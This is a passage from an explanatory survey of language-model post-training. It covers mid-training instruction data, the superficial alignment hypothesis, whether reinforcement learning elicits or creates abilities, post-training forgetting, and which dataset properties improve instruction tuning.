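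Worked examples in the prompt reduce this ambiguity. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) trained 90 models and compared base models given such examples with instruction-tuned versions. The base version of Llama-2 13B scored close to chance without examples, but base models given examples tended to do well on the same tasks as the tuned ones.

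### Instructions in the pretraining data

All these studies assume that the base model has not had any instruction tuning. The similar results for the February 2024 OLMo model show that response tuning can work without deliberately adding instruction data to pretraining.

Later base models are different, largely because developers have added a stage called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase between pretraining and post-training, shorter than pretraining and usually longer than post-training. Mid-training mixes general text with more specialised material, often including instructions. Developers normally release the resulting model as the base model.

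OLMo 2, the successor to Hewitt's model, is an example. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), its mid-training data pool contained 17 billion tokens from the FLAN collection, about 70 times as many as Google used to tune the original FLAN. The OLMo 2 base models in Laubrock's experiments had therefore probably been trained on many instructions before their official fine-tuning.

*Olmo 3* gives a full breakdown of its 100 billion mid-training tokens. FLAN accounts for 5.0%, and the instruction-tuning data of Tülu 3 for 1.1%. Another 8% or so is written-out reasoning, and about 14% is machine-written questions and answers. The developers say they included the instructions and reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The Tülu 3 portion alone contains 1.45 million examples and about 1,500 times as many tokens as LIMA.

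Assistant-style text also influenced how the developers of Olmo 3 selected ordinary web pages. They trained a classifier to rate page quality, and its examples of good text included chatbot conversations. Pages that resembled those conversations would tend to score higher, and the developers repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the pretraining data.

Even small amounts of instruction data seem to have an effect. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites studies in which about 1% instruction data considerably reduced how much instruction tuning a model needed afterwards. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes a model trained to fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text. Instructions made up 2.5% of its pretraining data, and the paper credits them for the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions without examples or further tuning.

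The developers of many other models have not published the training data, so researchers have to infer it from the models' behaviour. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 maths questions with no template and used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether each response was an attempt to answer. Every response from the Qwen2.5 models was an attempt to answer. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest share of such responses, and Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure" base model.

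On five maths tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% when given only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's chat template and 23.8% with four worked examples. Examples normally help a model trained only on ordinary documents. Qwen's developers had used data from a chat model in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this data consisted of questions followed directly by answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) warns that Qwen2.5 may not represent base models in general, because it had already learned to follow instructions from synthetic pretraining data.

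A base model may respond to plain requests but fail when they are formatted with a chat template. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when the prompt contained the template's special tokens. Olmo 3's developers compared special tokens and blank lines as ways to separate turns in the mid-training data, and chose blank lines.

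### Whether the results hold for current models

A "base model" is still one that has had no post-training, but it may now have seen instructions during pretraining. Developers who don't add instructions on purpose may still collect them from the web, along with text that chatbots wrote. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model because nobody can rule out that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, trained on the output of other models.

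The practical finding of LIMA and its successors probably holds for current models and may be even easier to reproduce, since a small amount of tuning should work at least as well on a model that has already seen a million instructions. This also helps explain how developers can build speech models without spoken instruction data. But the same experiment would now be weaker evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. If a thousand examples turned Olmo 3's base model into an assistant, they might only be bringing back what it learned in mid-training.

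Testing what ordinary text teaches now requires a model whose pretraining data is known. Patel and colleagues pretrained such models on ordinary documents and compared them with models they pretrained entirely on instructions and answers. Given the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:", even the models trained on documents responded reasonably, with few badly garbled outputs, but they were much less accurate. On MixEval, a collection of questions from academic tests, the model pretrained on the larger corpus of documents scored 24.0%, while its counterpart pretrained on instructions scored 33.0%. However, the instruction-trained models almost always gave long answers, even where a short one would do.

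Some developers are removing the boundary between pretraining and instruction tuning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds prompts and written-out reasoning to the last fifth of a small model's pretraining, making up to a third of each batch. The model then goes straight to reinforcement learning, with no separate instruction tuning. Any estimate of how much training such a model needed to follow instructions has to include the instructions in its pretraining data.

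## Does post-training add abilities or make existing ones easier to reach?

In the LIMA paper's version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. The best-known argument for the hypothesis is the success of tuning on a thousand examples.

The paper left "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" undefined. Suppose a base model solves 5% of some maths problems and its tuned version solves 60%. A critic can say that tuning taught the model maths, and a supporter can reply that it taught the model to write out its working, which is a format. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues trace two problems to this vagueness. Supporters offered seemingly unrelated kinds of evidence, showing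 that a model can be adapted with few examples, few changed weights or a prompt alone. Critics attacked readings of the hypothesis that its supporters might not share.

### Accuracy keeps rising with more examples

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested the hypothesis mainly on tasks with checkable answers. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on one task at a time, with datasets of increasing size. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

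P = a · D^(1/b)

For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the fitted curve was accuracy (%) = 19.47 × D^(1/7.66), where D is the number of training examples. It gives 36% accuracy after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by 1.35. For programming, the same model's exponent was 1/23.43, so a tenfold increase multiplies accuracy by only 1.10. The curve can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and with so few dataset sizes another slowly rising curve might fit as well. But maths accuracy clearly kept improving beyond 1,000 examples.

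GPT-4o then sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. The content of the examples also mattered. The version tuned on 1,000 maths examples solved 46.5% of the problems, compared with 14.7% for the LIMA version.

Part of the improvement may still come from skills the base model had but did not apply, because the test prompts contained no worked examples. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may have taught the models to apply their reasoning effectively.

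A second experiment used facts that Llama-3 8B could not have learned in pretraining. The team collected 100 news events from after the model's training data ended and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. The direct question might ask which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the two-step question might ask who that artist's father is. The team compared the base model with a version already tuned on two-step questions about older facts. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

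| How the model received the news | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Tuned, direct | Tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Training on the direct questions | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| In the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The direct scores in the second row mostly measure memorisation, because the models had trained on the same questions. The two-step scores are more informative because they show that a model can learn new facts after pretraining and use them, and that it does so better if earlier tuning has taught it how to combine facts.

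### Post-training as elicitation

Lambert describes post-training as elicitation, meaning that it extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares it to a Formula 1 season. A team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then spends the season improving the aerodynamics and making other adjustments. The best teams gain more from these changes than from the next year's chassis. He gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions, though most of its pretraining was unchanged.

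Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and improve its chat scores, but he thinks they often do little for harder skills. Reinforcement learning can change more than style, leading a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on many difficult tests.

He also considers reinforcement learning the best evidence for elicitation. One team improved a model's maths by tuning it on up to 14.3 million examples, and reinforcement learning with a few thousand prompts now achieves much higher scores. If so few problems are enough, the ability was presumably there already. However, the number of prompts understates the amount of training, because a model makes many attempts at each prompt and receives feedback on all of them. Newer base models may also have started with more mathematical ability.

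### Measuring an ability by the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the undefined terms with a quantity. A task T consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

The program has to contain everything it uses. One that solved 90% of school maths problems would need to handle English, plan a solution and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version gives the program free access to a model's weights, θ:

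C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ

The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. If the shortest program were a billion bits long without the model and 5,000 bits long with it, the model would supply almost all of that information. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks the length is large without the model and small with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for "small", so they study how the score changes with program length.

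No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so the researchers can only build programs that work and measure their length. Each estimate is therefore an upper bound. If a 5,000-bit program scores 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits, but an undiscovered 1,000-bit program might score the same. The researchers also had no good way to estimate the complexity without a model, so they assume their tasks are complex to begin with.

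They built programs in three main ways:

- **Prompts.** The program stores a few examples and places them before each question.
- **Training data.** The program stores more examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers.
- **Added weights.** The program stores a trained set of LoRA weights and attaches them to the model.

The model itself compresses any stored text. A token takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns it, so a token with probability one half takes one bit. The length includes the program's own code but not standard software libraries.

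The base models were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion). Most experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before Olmo 3's developers added instruction data in mid-training. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary pretraining than repeating LIMA on the released base models would be.

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is about 545 bytes, the length of a short paragraph, and well over half of it must be code. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

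These results are compatible with the power law. The first few thousand bits bring a large gain, and each further gain takes many more bits. A task can therefore be simple at a target score of 70% and very complex at 95%, which is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the target score in their definition.

### What post-training does to program length

The team then compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, the smaller Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%, and SmolLM3 needed one of about 6.2 gigabytes before its score levelled off at 58.4%. After post-training, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and neither model gained much from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the strong performance that pretraining makes possible.

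The true complexity is probably far below the published bound of 6.2 gigabytes. SmolLM3's 3 billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the program evidently contained a complete retrained copy of the model. The model was retrained on a maths dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits. In principle, a program could store the dataset and repeat the training, which would make it more than a thousand times shorter.

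Program length may have collapsed after post-training because the weights took in information that a program would otherwise have to supply. This is a simpler explanation than resurfaced knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that both models' post-training data included material based on GSM8K's training problems and on IFEval's constraints. The paper counts only the first stage of training as pretraining, so the comparison probably also includes the effects of mid-training. Program length falls whether post-training uncovered an ability or taught it, because it measures how easy the ability is to reach.

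### What a base model can already produce

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to establish what the base model could already do. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce within limited budgets for sampling, search and training. They call post-training elicitation when it makes these behaviours more likely, and creation when it makes other behaviours accessible.

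The definition has to mention a budget because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 256 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | nearly 100% |
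| 1 in 10 million | 0.003% | 1% |

A solution in the middle row is out of reach with 256 attempts but easy to reach with 100,000.

Reinforcement learning can produce dramatic improvements without creating anything in this sense. With the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in InstructGPT, the ideal result of training is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability for response y, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose right answers have a total probability of 0.1% and earn a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn 0. With β at 0.2, training raises the probability of a right answer to 13%. With β at 0.1, it reaches 96%. A test that allows one attempt would show a huge gain, although the base model already produced a right answer about once in a thousand attempts. A response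 with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

Some solutions depend on a long series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling almost never finds them. According to Li and Liu, training can reach these only by changing how the model finds solutions, for example with search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps. Demonstrations from a stronger model can also add behaviour that the base model would not produce. On this view, SFT can create abilities and reinforcement learning can merely elicit existing ones, depending on where the successful responses come from.

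*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes such a combination. The method adds a teacher's guidance to a few problems on which every attempt fails, so that some attempts succeed and training can reinforce them. Pass@256 improved more consistently than with plain reinforcement learning.

Li and Liu ran no experiments and offer no standard way to measure accessible support. To apply the idea, researchers need to know the pretraining data and be able to calculate how likely each solution was.

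### Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles

Chess comes close to meeting both conditions. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

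For each test position, the team estimated the probability of every legal move from 128 sampled chains of reasoning. They looked for correct moves that were nearly absent after SFT, with a probability below 5% and a rank outside the model's top three. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often brought nearly absent correct moves into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred.

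On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% of the probability to a wrong move. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, but the correct move's probability was still low. During reinforcement learning, the correct move became the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

In one model with 50 million parameters, reinforcement learning evidently changed the order of the moves in many positions. If it had only made the model more confident in its existing preferences, raising every SFT probability to the same power and rescaling should roughly reproduce the probabilities after reinforcement learning. The best such power accounted for only 17% of the difference.

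By Li and Liu's standard, this was often not creation. A move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time, so it was already accessible. But a puzzle may require several such moves. Three 4% moves in a row have a joint probability of about 1 in 16,000, and 16 attempts would find them only 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning could therefore make a whole solution accessible by raising the probability of moves that were individually accessible. The 5% threshold also puts moves that the model would often sample in the same group as moves that it would almost never try.

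The training and test puzzles had no positions in common, so the correct moves in the test positions must have become more likely because of what the model learned from other puzzles. This is learning in the ordinary sense. A formula that adjusts the probabilities of responses to one prompt doesn't explain how that learning carries over to new prompts.

Other results suggest that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles that models solved on the first attempt, but for the larger models the share solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to reinforcement learning strengthening wrong moves. Models with lower pretraining loss also performed better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value.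 For ten versions of a model with 20 million parameters, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles, depending mainly on how well pretraining had gone. The link between pretraining loss and later performance also appeared in a language model with about a billion parameters trained on maths.

General language models seem to lack this foundation in chess. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B stopped improving on chess puzzles during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning them first on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 made their explanations fuller but did not raise the level at which their puzzle performance stopped improving. The paper suggests that the models had learned too little about chess in pretraining.

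### The same dispute in maths

According to Shen and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found that base models match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts, while another by Yuan and colleagues found that training combines existing skills into new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a fall in pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, doesn't show that a model learned nothing new. Too much training on problems that a model already solves can make its attempts less varied, and that loss can outweigh gains on harder problems.

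The paper tracked maths problems that a base model had not solved in 256 attempts, and a non-trivial fraction became solvable during training. Some of these gains may reflect luck, because a problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of going unsolved in any given set of 256. Luck is a less likely explanation for the result of a second experiment, in which training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's overall score. Training on easier problems could lower it. Whether a study finds new abilities using pass@256 may therefore depend on which problems the model trained on.

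### What post-training erases

Post-training can also remove abilities, or appear to. Average scores hide much of this because newly correct answers make up for lost ones. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2026), Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models question by question. They counted how many answers went from right to wrong after a stage of training, and how many went from wrong to right.

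Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so a question the model guessed right before training and got wrong afterwards can look like lost knowledge. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right before training and 65% after. If it picks at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, three quarters of its guesses will be wrong. Those wrong guesses make up 40% of the questions before training, so it must also have guessed right on 13.3%. By chance, 35% of those lucky answers would be wrong the second time, which is 4.7% of all questions. If 15% of all questions went from right to wrong, subtracting that 4.7% gives a corrected figure for forgetting of 10.3%.

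The table shows corrected losses and gains relative to the base model, as percentages of all questions. The middle column gives results for a Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

| Questions (lost / gained) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 / 3.9 | 29.0 / 2.8 | 15.2 / 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 / 10.8 | 11.7 / 10.8 | 15.3 / 7.7 |
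| Science and technology | 5.9 / 15.1 | 6.4 / 19.3 | 4.4 / 9.5 |
| Logic | 10.9 / 17.0 | 4.8 / 28.9 | 4.6 / 9.0 |
| Maths, multiple-choice | 7.3 / 19.3 | 3.3 / 35.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
| All | 10.8 / 11.4 | 9.3 / 15.4 | 6.7 / 8.2 |

After instruction tuning, about one in nine of Llama 3.1 8B's answers went from right to wrong, but gains on other questions offset these losses. The share of questions it knew, after correction for guessing, therefore rose slightly, from 54.5% to 55.1%. Larger Qwen models lost somewhat less than smaller ones. Narrow training data did the most damage. OpenMath2, a Llama model tuned on maths, lost 28.8% and gained 4.2%.

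A model that stops answering questions correctly after further training may still have the knowledge it needs. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number where the question called for a letter. The models specialised in coding appeared to forget a great deal when the prompt contained only instructions, but much less when it contained worked examples. Harmon and colleagues therefore say that their measure may record a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has. Laubrock's results show that this can happen, since probes could still use the models to identify who had written a text, even though the models' own answers had become worse. Similarly, a higher score may not mean that a model has learned something new. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement after instruction tuning to better elicitation.

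### Which disagreements are about facts?

Lambert cites Raghavendra's paper as clear evidence that post-training can teach new skills. Both sides agree that tuning on more examples improves a model's maths, and they differ mostly in how they describe the improvement. Lambert regards most such gains as elicitation because pretraining probably already exposed the model to the skill, while Raghavendra and colleagues treat better reasoning as evidence that models do not learn all their capabilities in pretraining.

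The definition of capability can decide the answer in advance. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts training as an expansion of capability only if the trained model solves some problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this is nearly impossible, because a language model gives almost every text some probability and so would eventually produce almost any solution. With a limit of 256 attempts, the same training run could easily count as an expansion.

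Other claims are factual, and two of them are false. A small set of examples does not bring out all of a model's ability in maths, where accuracy kept rising well beyond a thousand examples. Models can also gain knowledge after pretraining, since they can learn about later events. The original hypothesis, that models gain their knowledge and abilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, is harder to refute because nobody has measured the share.

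Another factual question is how often reinforcement learning makes a solution likely when the base model would practically never find it. The chess experiments show that it can make rare moves more likely in positions the model has not trained on, but not how rare the complete solutions were before training. To answer the question for large language models, researchers would need to sample the base model a preset number of times and check that the solutions were absent from its pretraining data. Few developers publish enough of that data for anyone else to check.

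## Which properties of a dataset make the tuned model better?

Instruction-tuning datasets usually differ in several ways at once. OpenAI's 13,000 demonstrations produced a better assistant than a million FLAN examples, but the two sets had different writers, requests and styles of answer, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered. Experiments that change one property and hold the others fixed are more informative.

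### Who writes the examples

Handwritten demonstrations like InstructGPT's are slow and expensive to produce, so developers soon began using language models to write them. For Self-Instruct (2022), researchers put a few tasks from a small human-written collection in GPT-3's prompt and had it write new tasks with answers. After removing near-copies, they tuned GPT-3 on its own output. In 2023, a Stanford team adapted the method for Alpaca, using a stronger OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples and tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on them. *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) still divides synthetic data into data that a model writes for itself and data from a teacher model.

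Later methods can work without the human-written tasks. Magpie gives a tuned model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model writes a plausible request and then answers it. Data generated this way makes up 40% of SmolTalk, an open dataset of about a million conversations.

Machine-written examples cost little to produce but vary in quality, so developers filter them. A judge model can score each request and response, and a program can delete duplicates. Developers also remove examples that share long runs of words with test questions, because a model trained on a test question may reproduce a memorized answer.

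### From web page to training pair

Suppose a blog post tells a family story and then gives a tiramisu recipe. In Liang and colleagues' method, a language model reads the post and writes questions, such as "Why does tiramisu turn watery?" and "What did the author's aunt use instead of rum?" It then rates each question's quality from 1 to 10, assesses its difficulty, and notes whether answering it would take further information. The question about the aunt is rejected because nobody could answer it without the post. Rejecting it at this stage means the model doesn't have to write an answer to it. The model then uses the post to write a full answer to the other question.

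The new pair could then go through the checks that *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) applied to existing datasets. A judge model labels the pair "advice seeking" and rates the request as excellent. A reward model scores the answer at, say, 2.1 and another model's answer to the same question at 0.6. The difference, 1.5, serves as the measure of response quality. If the median for excellent requests is 1.2, the pair stays. Finally, a program checks it for duplicates and test questions and puts it into the chat template.

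Which examples the filter keeps depends on the model used as the judge. When Djuhera and colleagues tried Qwen2-72B instead of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen rated far more requests as excellent, so the same rule would have kept different examples.

### Correct answers

Developers who train models on written-out reasoning usually discard solutions with a wrong final answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, which gave 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong solutions. They then tuned copies of the same models on one set or the other. On five maths tests, the models tuned on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those tuned on right ones. Adding wrong solutions to right ones also helped. When Qwen3-1.7B had only 512 right solutions to learn from, adding five wrong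 ones for each raised its average from 20.4% to 26.4%.

A solution with a wrong answer can still show how to break a problem into parts and follow a long argument to its end, because the error may affect only a step or two. *Shape of Thought* (2025) gives a similar explanation for its finding that wrong solutions from stronger models can teach more than human-written ones.

The two sets that Yu and colleagues compared were not perfectly matched, though. The set of wrong solutions was 16% larger and must have included a higher share from hard problems, and either difference could have offset some of the harm. The finding also concerns long solutions, so it may not apply to a one-line answer with the wrong date, which contains nothing else for the model to learn.

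Correct solutions, on the other hand, can still be poor training data. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two sets of correct solutions that the same model wrote for the same problems, matched in number and length. For one set, the model was shown the answer and told to justify it. Training on that set gave much worse results, although a filter for correctness would accept both. The harm came from the instruction to justify the answer, not from seeing it, and appeared only on tasks where the trained model has to derive an answer, not on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Presumably a model that justifies a known answer leaves out the steps needed to find it.

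### Variety and difficulty

To test variety, Yu and colleagues collected 64,000 solutions for each dataset but spread them over different numbers of problems, from 500 problems with 128 attempts each to 16,000 problems with 4 each. They trained only on the correct solutions. Average accuracy hardly changed in any of the four base models. But all the problems were mathematical, so the result is weak evidence about variety between kinds of task, which clearly helped FLAN.

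The problems didn't have to be difficult to help. In another experiment, the team kept only problems that the base model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 for Qwen3-8B and 643 for Qwen3-14B. Training on them still improved results on other tests. The models can't have gained much new knowledge from problems they could already solve, so they must have learned something about how to reason.

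Selecting the hardest examples can do real damage. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared ways of choosing 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million. One way to measure difficulty is the base model's loss on an example. Another is the IFD score:

IFD = loss on the response given the request / loss on the response alone

If the request for a tiramisu recipe lowers the average loss on the recipe from 2.0 to 1.2, the score is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6. A score near 1 means the request hardly helps the model predict the response, which the method treats as a sign of difficulty.

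The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. The average covers seven tests, including the three in the other columns. SQuAD consists of questions about a given passage.

| How the 326,000 examples were chosen | Average | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 44.5 | 33.9 | 18.0 | 81.5 |
| At random, evenly across sources | 47.5 | 43.2 | 21.8 | 87.9 |
| Highest loss | 36.6 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 80.3 |
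| Medium loss | 41.3 | 20.7 | 13.3 | 86.2 |
| Highest IFD | 35.7 | 57.4 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| By hand (the Tülu 2 mixture) | 49.5 | 54.4 | 22.7 | 86.9 |
| Similar to the target tasks (RDS+) | 50.9 | 45.6 | 35.2 | 89.0 |

All three selections based on loss did worse on average than choosing at random. High loss can mean that an example is hard, but also that it is garbled or unusual.

### The mix of skills

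The first two rows of the table isolate the effect of the mix of sources. Most of the pool came from FLAN and a similar collection, so most of an ordinary random sample did too. Sampling evenly from all the sources raised the average by three points without adding any examples.

The benefit did not appear in the average when Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Tülu 3 pool, where the two samples scored 74.6 and 74.7. Even sampling raised the programming score from 76.4 to 87.2 but lowered the GSM8K score from 81.2 to 76.0. Both random samples also beat the official Tülu 3 mixture of the same size, which averaged 73.3. Choosing a mix by hand is evidently hard even for experienced developers, and the best choice depends on which skills they value.

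RDS+, the method in the last row, makes that choice explicit by starting with sample questions for each target task. It compares the model's internal states for each sample with those for each candidate, then takes the nearest candidates for each sample in turn. For GSM8K, it picked more examples with written-out reasoning. But the samples came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so some of the improvement comes from preparing for those particular tests.

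### Tülu and SmolTalk compared

*Fixing It in Post* gives the most detailed comparison of two open mixtures, Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. The developers of the Tülu 3 mixture selected its 939,000 examples from about 23 million candidate prompts to cover a broad range of skills. SmolTalk's developers built it to help small models converse well.

Djuhera and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B assign each example to one of 12 task categories and rate its request on a five-step scale from very poor to excellent. They also recorded difficulty, language and safety, but these had little connection with quality. For single exchanges, they scored responses with the reward model, as in the tiramisu example. Generating comparison responses for whole conversations would have been impractical, so Llama scored the conversations from 0 to 5. About 90% got a 5, so the score did little to separate good conversations from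 mediocre ones. Labelling failed for less than 3% of the examples.

In both Tülu and SmolTalk, the judge rated more than 80% of the requests as good or excellent. The datasets differed more in content and form. Maths made up 36% of Tülu and 23% of SmolTalk, while editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together made up about 10% of Tülu and 30% of SmolTalk. About 95% of Tülu's examples were single exchanges, whereas 70% of SmolTalk's were longer conversations. Clearer requests generally came with better responses in single exchanges, but a vague opening mattered less in longer conversations because the user often clarified it later.

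The team first tried selecting on quality alone. It took a sample of about 100,000 examples from each dataset and kept requests rated excellent whose responses scored 5 or, for single exchanges, above the median. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.3 on 14 tests when tuned on the resulting 80,000 examples, compared with 48.1 for the Tülu sample and 48.9 for the SmolTalk sample. The filter distorted the mix of requests, reducing requests for information to 12% of the data, from 25% in Tülu and 20% in SmolTalk. This happened partly because the judge rated 96% of Tülu's maths requests as excellent, but only 34% of its requests for information.

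The second recipe relaxed the quality thresholds only for task categories that had shrunk. This added about 3,000 examples and raised the average to 48.6, with gains of about 2.8 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on HumanEval, a programming test. The SmolTalk sample still scored slightly higher.

Applying the second recipe to the full datasets produced a mixture called TuluTalk. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores after tuning on each dataset.

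| Training data | Examples | Average of 14 tests | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.7 | 12.5 | 50.6 | 34.8 |
| Tülu | 939,000 | 50.3 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 58.5 |
| SmolTalk | 1.04 million | 51.4 | 74.5 | 74.8 | 54.5 |
| Both, unfiltered | 1.98 million | 50.7 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 55.9 |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 51.6 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 56.5 |

TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk is only 0.24 points, too small to mean much without repeated runs. The order was the same after DPO, with 53.1 for TuluTalk, 53.0 for SmolTalk and 51.9 for Tülu. TuluTalk also led by a small margin on the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. The unfiltered combination is more instructive because it had more than twice as many examples as TuluTalk, yet averaged lower than SmolTalk alone. No dataset scored highest on every benchmark, and all four lowered the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test,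 by one to two points from the base model's 65.0.

### The number of examples

The samples in this study had the same mix of tasks as the full datasets, so comparing the two also shows the effect of adding more examples. The first 100,000 examples raised the average from 41.7 to 48.1 for Tülu and 48.9 for SmolTalk. The remaining 840,000 or more added only 2.3 and 2.5 points, respectively. This fits the slow gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found in maths.

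A well-chosen subset can train a model as well as a much larger dataset. With RDS+, 326,000 examples gave an average score of 50.9, compared with 50.8 for the full pool of 5.8 million, and selections of more than a million also beat the full pool. On Alpaca's data, *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that random subsets of 1% to 15% always produced a worse LLaMA-7B than the full set, while well-chosen subsets produced a better one. The improvement therefore came from the choice of examples, not from using fewer of them.

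*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) repeats this result with newer models. It selects examples that make a varied set of difficult tasks easier for the model when placed in its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral did better on nearly every test when tuned on 10% of a version of Alpaca with GPT-4 answers than when tuned on all of it.

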